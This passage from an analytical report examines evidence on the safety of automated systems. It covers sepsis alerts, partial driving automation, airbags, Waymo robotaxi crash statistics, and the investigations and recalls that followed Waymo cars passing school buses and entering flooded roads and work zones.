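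Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from doctors, so the alerts could not influence who received the tests and antibiotics that help define sepsis. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis. For the definition in the table, it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which is often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis.

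Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts helped patients. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the revised version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the weaker original.

### Sepsis alerts that improved care

Inaccurate alerts can still help if someone acts on them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For 285 of them, the medical record displayed a warning flag and the software notified a pharmacist. These patients waited a median of 2.3 hours for antibiotics, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Over the next 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

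The trial took place at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which used Epic's original model before switching to the revised one. If the original model triggered the flags, as seems likely, a weak detector helped patients once the hospital had assigned a pharmacist to respond.

SCREEN, a much larger trial in Saudi Arabia, had more ambiguous results. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues switched on sepsis alerts in hospital wards at randomly chosen times between 2019 and 2021. According to NEJM Journal Watch, nurses and doctors received an alert when a patient met at least two of three criteria for breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Before a ward's alerts were switched on, the software generated the same alerts but did not display them.

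Of 60,055 patients, 3.2 percent died in hospital within 90 days with the alerts and 3.1 percent without them, according to Critical Care Reviews. After the researchers adjusted for ward and date, the alerts were associated with a 15 percent lower risk of death. The adjustment was necessary because more patients joined the alert group later in the pandemic, and 11.8 percent of that group had COVID-19 on admission, against 5.2 percent of the others. But the estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on the statistical model.

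The alert group also had more *Clostridioides difficile* bowel infections, which antibiotics can trigger (0.6 against 0.5 percent), and more patients who newly needed dialysis or similar treatment (4.5 against 3.6 percent). These differences remained after adjustment. The trial supports using the alerts but also gives hospitals a reason to watch for overtreatment.

Pooled results are more favourable. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with alerts. Such studies often compare a hospital before and after it installs a system, so part of the benefit may come from other improvements the hospital made at the same time.

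### Attention under partial automation

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver is still responsible for watching the road. Watching is hard when nothing happens for long periods. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer like a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half hour. A driver who sees the car drive well also has less reason to keep checking, as may have happened with Uber's operator in Tempe.

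In a 2020 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, drivers used a Volvo with lane centring for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

Cars try to prevent this with attention warnings. In 2024 IIHS reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds, and the warnings escalated much further only 16 times because a driver failed to respond. But a nudge shows only that a hand is on the wheel, and drivers could learn to give one without paying more attention to the road. Both studies were small, and neither could show whether inattention led to more crashes.

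### Crash records and Tesla's claims

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims, reported in 2024 that they had found little evidence that partial automation affected how often Nissan and BMW cars crashed. Some Nissans with partial automation crashed less often, but this was also true on slower roads, where drivers were unlikely to be using it, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats, which are conveniences, not safety features.

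Tesla claims a large benefit from Autopilot, reporting one crash for every 6.69 million miles with it in use in the second quarter of 2025, and one for every 963,000 miles when its drivers were not using it. The rates differ sevenfold, but people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

Suppose automation has no effect on crashes, and drivers crash once every 2 million miles on motorways and once every 500,000 miles elsewhere. If 90 percent of automated miles and 30 percent of manual miles are on motorways, drivers will crash about once every 1.5 million automated miles and once every 650,000 manual miles, so the automation will look more than twice as safe. Drivers may also switch it off in bad weather or heavy traffic, which would widen the gap. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages, most of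 the apparent advantage disappeared.

The insurers' comparison has the opposite weakness, because it covers all the miles an equipped car travels, including those with the system off. If drivers use partial automation on roads that account for 8 percent of their crashes, and it prevents a quarter of those, their total crashes fall by only 2 percent, which is hard to detect in insurance claims. The IIHS and HLDI data therefore cannot rule out a small benefit or a small harm, but they do not support a claim as large as Tesla's. A fair test would compare similar drivers on the same roads in the same conditions, with the system on and off.

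### Risk compensation

A broader theory holds that people who feel safer choose to take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US car safety rules had not reduced total road deaths, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, proposing in his theory of risk homeostasis that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to return to it. Under this theory, a safety device has no lasting effect on accidents unless it changes the target.

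Some evidence suggests that people adjust to safety devices. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as those without, and the drivers who had them braked harder and drove more aggressively. Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working and learn what they make possible. It is harder to see how they would adapt to a device they never notice until a crash.

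Full compensation is much harder to defend. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied US seat belt laws and found that greater belt use reduced deaths among people in cars. They found no significant sign of the extra deaths among other road users that Peltzman's argument predicts. US road deaths per person have also fallen by about half since the mid-1960s, even though Americans now drive much more. Wilde's supporters can reply that people's target level of risk has fallen, but unless they measure that target separately, their reply could explain any result.

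This theory isn't needed to explain inattention under partial automation, since a driver who wants no extra risk may still lose concentration after an hour in which the car needed no help. A camera that checks where the driver is looking addresses inattention, whereas Wilde wanted to give people reasons to choose less risk, such as rewards for driving without an accident.

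## Average benefits and the harms they leave out

A safety device can help one group and harm another even without the extra risk-taking that Peltzman expected. Airbags in American cars of the 1990s saved far more people than they killed, but many of those they killed were children and small adults, whom the government's crash test did not represent. Waymo's robotaxis now injure people much less often per mile than human drivers do, but critics and supporters disagree about how much that average can justify.

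### Why early airbags were so forceful

In 1984 the US Department of Transportation required new cars to protect people automatically, with airbags or self-fastening belts. According to NHTSA, the department particularly wanted to protect people who did not wear seat belts, when only 12.5 percent of people wore them. The airbag test therefore used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, in the front seat of a car that hit a rigid barrier at 30 mph.

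An airbag has to inflate quickly to catch an unbelted man. In a crash, the car stops in about a tenth of a second while he keeps moving, and halfway through the stop he is already about 17 centimetres closer to the dashboard. The sensor needs some of that time to detect the crash, so the bag has to fill in roughly 0.03 seconds, and it bursts out of its cover at more than 100 mph. An airbag for a belted man could inflate more gently, because the belt would provide much of the restraint.

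The force of an inflating airbag can kill someone who is touching its cover or sitting a few inches from it. Short drivers sit close to the steering wheel to reach the pedals, and a rear-facing infant seat puts the baby's head next to the passenger's airbag. The Mercatus Center (1998) noted that most of the older children who died were not properly belted and that braking before the crash had thrown them forward.

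By November 1996, NHTSA had linked passenger airbags to the deaths of 31 children and a 98-year-old woman. It had also found that airbags killed 19 drivers in minor or moderate crashes. By late 1998, the total had risen to 105 deaths.

IIHS, the insurers' research group, has attributed more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags. NHTSA estimates that they saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017, or roughly 170 for each person they killed. But NHTSA (2000) compared how often front-seat occupants died in cars with and without airbags, and found that most of the lives saved were in crashes that changed the car's speed by more than 20 mph. Many of the people killed by airbags were in slower crashes that they would otherwise have survived with little or no injury.

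The average benefit of passenger airbags concealed a danger to children. In 1997, Elisa Braver and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that the airbags reduced front passengers' deaths in frontal crashes by 18 percent overall, but that the risk of death for children under 10 was 34 percent higher with an airbag than without one.

### Weaker bags and smaller dummies

In 1997 NHTSA let manufacturers use a milder test, in which a sled jolts the car's body instead of crashing it. Most manufacturers fitted less powerful air bags from the 1998 model year. Some experts predicted that more unbelted adults would die, but later crash data showed no overall loss of protection for adults, so the original bags seem to have been much more forceful than most people needed. The data also showed far fewer deaths caused by the bags, partly because parents were moving their children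 to the back seat. Researchers could not rule out a somewhat higher risk of death for some unbelted drivers, and found some evidence of more serious chest injuries among them.

The standard's crash tests still used only average-sized male dummies when NHTSA proposed new rules in the Federal Register (1998). Congress had told the agency to improve protection for people of different sizes while minimising the risk from airbags to children and others. NHTSA's final rule, issued in May 2000, added dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old. Manufacturers could make the passenger bag inflate gently enough for a child, or fit sensors that switched it off when a child was in the seat. The rule also lowered the top speed for the unbelted test to 25 mph.

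The female dummy is about 4 feet 11 inches tall and weighs 108 pounds, smaller than about 95 percent of American women. Under the original rule, belted tests ran at up to 30 mph with this dummy and up to 35 mph with the average-size male dummy. NHTSA later raised the limit for the female dummy to 35 mph.

The frontal crash standard still has no dummy the size of an average woman, and its small female dummy is largely a scaled-down version of the male one. In November 2025 the Department of Transportation released the design of a more realistic small female dummy, THOR-05F, but NHTSA had to complete further rules before it could require manufacturers to use it. In 2022 the agency's researchers estimated that women were about 18 percent more likely than men to die in a comparable crash in cars built before the 2010 model year, and about 6 percent more likely in newer ones. The gap narrowed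 while the old dummy was in use, but the estimates do not show how much the dummy contributed.

### Waymo's crash rates

To compare robotaxis with human drivers, researchers divide one crash rate by the other:

rate ratio = (robotaxi crashes / robotaxi miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

A ratio of 1 means no difference in crashes per mile, and 0.2 means 80 percent fewer. A collision between two human drivers counts as two crash involvements, because both cars' miles are in the denominator.

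*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study not yet published in a journal, examined Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver and had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

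The width of that interval depends almost entirely on the 64 Waymo crashes, since the human drivers had 900,509. The limits are the ratio divided and multiplied by about *e*^(1.96/√*a*), where *a* is the number of Waymo crashes. For 64 crashes this factor is 1.28. Only three of the crashes involved cyclists, which raises the factor to 3.1 and gives the cyclist ratio of 1.19 an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. That interval is too wide to show whether Waymo's cars were much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers.

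*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87 to 99 percent.

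Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. The table gives approximate counts that follow from its published percentages and totals:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
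| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injury | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

The benefit to cyclists is clear now that the data cover more than five times as many miles. But these intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The count of serious injuries could also rise slightly, because Waymo leaves a case out until it obtains the police report. Even if the true number were six, the reduction would be about 90 percent.

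### Choosing the human benchmark

About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, but robotaxi companies must report all of theirs to NHTSA. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for 32 percent of injury crashes going unreported. Teoh and colleagues left the human rate alone and excluded Waymo's most minor crashes instead. Applying Waymo's correction to their human rates makes them almost identical to Waymo's human benchmark in Phoenix and very close to it in Los Angeles.

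In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27, or about 1.9 after the correction. One likely reason for the gap is that Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes, while the IIHS figure covers the wider urban area.

Waymo's method is probably fairer to a taxi service, but San Francisco accounts for more than half of the crashes in its benchmark. With the lower figure for that city, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 71 percent instead of 82, and the number prevented would be about 440 instead of 841. Either would be a large benefit, but Waymo overstated the evidence when it announced in September 2026 that the data were "unequivocal" and that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury.

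The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo uses an attentive, sober driver as its standard in simulations, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Vehicle age explains little of Waymo's lower claim rate. In a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

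Robotaxis are also sometimes empty, as 31 of the 64 in the IIHS study were, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied driverless cars from several companies and found that 28 percent of their more severe crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent for human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo answers that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that most of Waymo's lower crash rate comes from the driving.

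Both independent studies also rely on crash descriptions that the companies write. Jang had a language model read them and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model's answer matched in only seven. People may read the descriptions more critically, but the IIHS researchers had to use them to decide which vehicle struck the other and how serious a crash was.

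These results apply to Waymo on the roads it has used. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage in enough detail for outsiders to calculate a comparable rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the federal data were too poor to continuously monitor a large expansion.

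### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. To see how much that proves, suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*). The upper 95 percent limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

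The 150,000-mile test for false braking follows from the same rule.

Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, which is compatible with a rate as high as 6 per 100 million miles (the 95% upper limit). That is almost three times the rate of about 2.2 for human drivers in the IIHS study. A fleet that matched those drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same record.

If a fleet has had some fatal crashes, the 3 becomes a larger number. At the human rate in the IIHS study, the mileage needed to show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet does better is:

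| Fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

Waymo's 271 million miles would be enough to support a claim about deaths with one fatal crash but not with two, regardless of who was at fault. In one such crash, in January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to make a separate claim about deaths.

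Measuring a self-driving fleet's death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below the human rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet with the average US death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before researchers could estimate its rate to within 20 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. Waymo combines miles from many software versions, and a new version or a new city could raise or lower that rate. And crashes are not fully independent when every car runs the same software, because one faulty update could cause several deaths before the company noticed.

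### What crash rates omit

Stopped robotaxis delayed ambulances in San Francisco, but a crash rate leaves out these delays because nothing collided. It also leaves out most of what CNN found in its 2026 investigation of Waymo. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the investigation, which drew on police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and videos of hundreds of incidents.

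Waymo's cars have been involved in many alleged traffic violations. They have driven into construction zones and flooded streets, failed to yield to pedestrians, and illegally passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone. NHTSA does look at violations. When it opened an investigation of Waymo in 2024, it had reports of 17 crashes and five other possible violations, according to Fortune (2024). But a violation that hurts nobody does not affect Waymo's published comparison with human drivers.

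San Francisco residents also reported near misses with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses to regulators, but the bill failed. Near-miss reports are useful because near misses happen more often than crashes and can reveal a dangerous pattern before anyone is hurt.

Some harm happens without a collision. One passenger had to climb out of a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that sudden braking has injured test drivers. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which a robotaxi brakes and two cars behind it collide without touching it. The police data behind the human benchmark have the same gap, but the omission matters more if robotaxis stop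 unexpectedly more often than people do.

Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, and complaints and videos cannot show whether human drivers do better, since they also block roads and ignore pedestrians, usually without being filmed. But crash statistics cannot show that Waymo does better in these respects either. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who wrote about the blackout, told CNN that robotaxis replace one set of transport problems with another.

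An overall rate also does not show who gets hurt. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark, and Waymo's car is usually the one in front. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended only 40 percent less often, and that difference could be due to chance.

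Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. Other drivers made serious mistakes in many of them. When Waymo's cars were at fault, they were almost always too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it should not include that crash.

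Waymo has about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as its benchmark predicts. People in vehicles behind its cars seem to benefit, but less than pedestrians or drivers at intersections do.

### Net benefit and risk transfer

Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, and the law professor William Widen argue that a lower overall crash rate is necessary but not sufficient. Koopman wants separate limits on negligent driving and on risk transfer, or making some people less safe to protect others. Suppose a fleet cuts deaths from 100 to 60 but raises the number of pedestrians among them from 20 to 30. It saves 40 lives, but pedestrians, who may never use the service, are 50 percent more likely to die. Early airbags similarly shifted risk onto children. Twenty years of safe driving would not excuse a driver in court for negligently running a red light and hitting someone, and Koopman sees no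 reason to treat a company's software more leniently.

Waymo's cars injure pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists much less often than human drivers do, and the company's published figures do not show a transfer of risk to any of these groups. The figures cannot rule out a transfer to smaller groups, such as children near schools or wheelchair users, or to patients waiting for an ambulance.

A crash in Santa Monica shows why the standard for negligence matters. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that on January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that its model estimated an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

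Waymo's car may well have reacted faster than any person could and still have been going too fast. Waymo's comparison appears to assume that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph when the child came into view. A careful driver might already have slowed down, because other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same braking, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

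The main reply to Koopman is that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled releasing automated cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers, or waiting years until they are much safer. Earlier release generally prevented more harm. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said the technology should be judged on "consistent data collected over millions of miles", not a single viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive.

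Delaying deployment causes harm. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If human drivers covered the same mileage each quarter for a year, there would be roughly 330 to 620 more injury crashes, depending on which San Francisco benchmark is used. The estimate assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same miles. A robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey adds a little risk instead, and Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit.

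But this is an argument against stopping the service, which most of Koopman's limits would not require. Making cars slow down near a school at drop-off time delays passengers by a few seconds. Adkins is right that one incident is weak evidence about an average, but the Cruise dragging revealed a serious defect that five million miles of driving had not. Ignoring such defects can also delay deployment. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the programmes at Uber and Cruise. Koopman's separate limits therefore seem justified where they are easy to meet. They are harder to justify if meeting one would keep a much safer fleet off the road for years.

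Better data could show how often the two sides conflict. Every company would have to report its miles by place and by whether the car had passengers, and its injuries by type of road user. Researchers would also need to measure violations and near misses in the same way for robotaxis and human drivers, for example per thousand pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. If robotaxis do better than careful drivers for every group, Koopman's limits would require giving up almost no benefit. If some group is worse off, the data could show how many people each choice would hurt, but regulators would still have to decide whether protecting the others justifies that harm.

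## How incident investigations find what testing missed

Between May and November 2025, school districts in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 cases of Waymo robotaxis illegally passing stopped school buses. The company's crash rates don't include these violations. The districts' reports and a television station's footage led to a recall and two federal investigations. A year later, the government opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked.

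### The steps of an investigation

Testing checks a system against the hazards its designers thought of. An investigation starts from harm or a narrow escape and works back to the causes, which may include some that nobody thought to test. It usually has six steps:

- Preserve the data. Investigators secure recordings, software logs and damaged parts before anyone overwrites, repairs or discards them.
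- Rebuild the timeline. They match the clocks of different recordings and work out what each person and machine could detect at each moment.
- Test alternative causes. They change one factor at a time, often in a simulation, to see whether the outcome changes.
- Issue findings. They state what happened, which causes the evidence supports and how sure they are.
- Change the system. The company or its regulator alters the design, the training or the places where the system may operate.
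- Check the change. Someone measures whether the problem has become rarer, and whether the fix has created a new one.

Evidence can disappear within hours. In 2023, the cockpit voice recorders on most American airliners kept only the last two hours of sound. The NTSB learned of the smoke-filled 737 over New Orleans eleven months after the incident, when any recording of the crew would normally have been overwritten. A quick repair can also destroy evidence, because engineers who replace faulty software may be unable to reproduce the fault unless they keep the old version.

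### What the NTSB and NHTSA can do

The NTSB is independent of the US Department of Transportation. It can demand records and determine a probable cause. It can also recommend changes, as it did after the MCAS crashes, but it cannot force anyone to adopt them. Companies with technical knowledge take part in its investigations. This gives the board access to people who understand the software but also have an interest in the result. US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

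NHTSA, part of the U.S. Department of Transportation, looks for safety defects in vehicles. It starts with a preliminary evaluation and may go on to an engineering analysis. If it finds a defect, it can ask the manufacturer for a recall, and it can order one after a hearing if the manufacturer refuses, though few cases get that far. A manufacturer that has found a safety defect must by law report it and offer a remedy, even though companies often call their recalls voluntary.

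A recall does not necessarily take vehicles off the road. Waymo had updated the software in all its cars three weeks before it filed the school bus recall.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. That month, a local station, WXIA-TV, broadcast footage of a Waymo driving around a bus.

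NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. Its file listed one report from the media and none from Waymo. The agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving two million miles a week.

Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses by November 20. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May, none with injuries. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes videos of them.

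Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software is designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on past children to clear the road.

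Waymo says its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On October 30 it decided to release a fix ahead of schedule, and updated the cars between November 5 and 17. The new software prioritises staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. The recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

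Most of the federal pressure came after the fix but before the recall. On November 24, Tanya Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later.

Waymo's explanation does not fit all the reports. The company says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, and it dates the first known event to September 22. Atlanta's count begins in May, so the August release cannot have caused the earliest cases, which the filing does not mention. Engineers could test the explanation by replaying the sensor recordings from all 25 cases through the pre-August software, the August release and the fix. If a car passes the bus in every version, the car has another fault.

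### The remote worker who answered "No"

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin met an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

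A Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus's extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five with human drivers, and none hit anyone.

Cameras on the bus recorded the vehicles that passed it, giving the investigators evidence independent of Waymo. The cameras could not have recorded the question and answer, so the investigators needed Waymo's records for those. From the video alone, they might reasonably have concluded that the software had failed to recognise the signals.

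The November fix would probably not have prevented this incident. The car had stopped and detected a possible active school bus, but a worker gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary report does not explain why. The video may have been unclear, or the passing traffic may have suggested that the bus had finished loading. The worker may also have been rushing to answer another car.

Investigators could show the same footage to other remote workers, without telling them what happened, and ask the same question. If many of them answered "No", Waymo would need to improve the picture or the wording. If almost none did, the investigators would look at this worker's training and workload.

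Waymo could also guard against a single wrong answer by requiring two workers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. This would make sense even if it caused more delays, because waiting needlessly behind a bus takes perhaps a minute, while passing one wrongly can kill a child.

Two days later, another Waymo passed an Austin school bus that was on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB opened its investigation that month, although none of the incidents involved a crash. It is also examining another passing on March 25 and a case in which Waymo vehicles drove past lowered railway crossing arms, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The board expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so its finding on the probable cause is not due until early 2027.

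### Whether the November update worked

On November 5, Waymo told the Austin district that it had updated its software to solve the problem. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the district then counted five more violations by November 20. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused.

Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout only began on November 5 and some of the cars may still have had the old software. But that also makes Waymo's assurance to the district premature.

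The district had counted 24 illegal passes by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Allowing for holidays, that is five more in about five school weeks, or about one a week, down from the 1.5 a week the district calculated in November. Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but the drop is too small to confirm this, since it could easily be due to chance.

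On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall remedy had worked. The agency wrote that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy (quoted in Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

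Both statements can be true. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished the update, and about 35 school weeks passed between the update and the query. If 20 incidents occurred in the first period and 21 in the second, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by 73 percent. NHTSA has not released the numbers that would show whether this happened. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing, notes that the total is marked confidential there.

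Waymo's claim about citations would be good evidence of improvement if it is complete. At 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks since March. Zero violations would imply that the rate had fallen by at least 90 percent, provided that the cars still met as many buses and the district still reported every violation. But the improvement would have come months after the update that was supposed to solve the problem.

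A recall query does not prove that the remedy failed. NHTSA may find that the update corrected the fault Waymo had identified and that the later incidents had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote workers. It could still seek a new or wider recall, because the danger to a child crossing the road is the same whatever the cause.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when documented violations should make a company stop operating, and points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars. Austin's request seems reasonable on the evidence available then, because it would have affected only a few hours of each school day and nobody outside Waymo could tell whether the fix worked.

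### Flooded roads and freeway work zones

Waymo has issued two more recalls in 2026 for cars that did not respond properly to a hazard. It limited where the cars could drive much sooner than it had acted on school buses:

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| What the cars did | Slowed or stopped, then drove on | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | Drove past closure signs or between cones |
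| First event in Waymo's account | September 22, 2025 | April 20, 2026 | April 11, 2026 |
| First response | Software update from November 5 | Limits on driving the same day | Limits on freeway driving after a review that began on April 20 |

The flood recall came after one empty car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the remedy as temporary. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it changed its maps and used weather information to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests the April limits had not been enough.

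The work zone problem also recurred. In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of planned closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

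Those two causes need different fixes. Software that detects the cones but swerves between them has to weigh the hazards differently, whereas software that doesn't recognise a work zone needs better detection. Waymo's June update was meant to address both, and also made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. Freeway trips resumed on June 25.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV will not lift the ban until Waymo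 shows it has corrected the problem.

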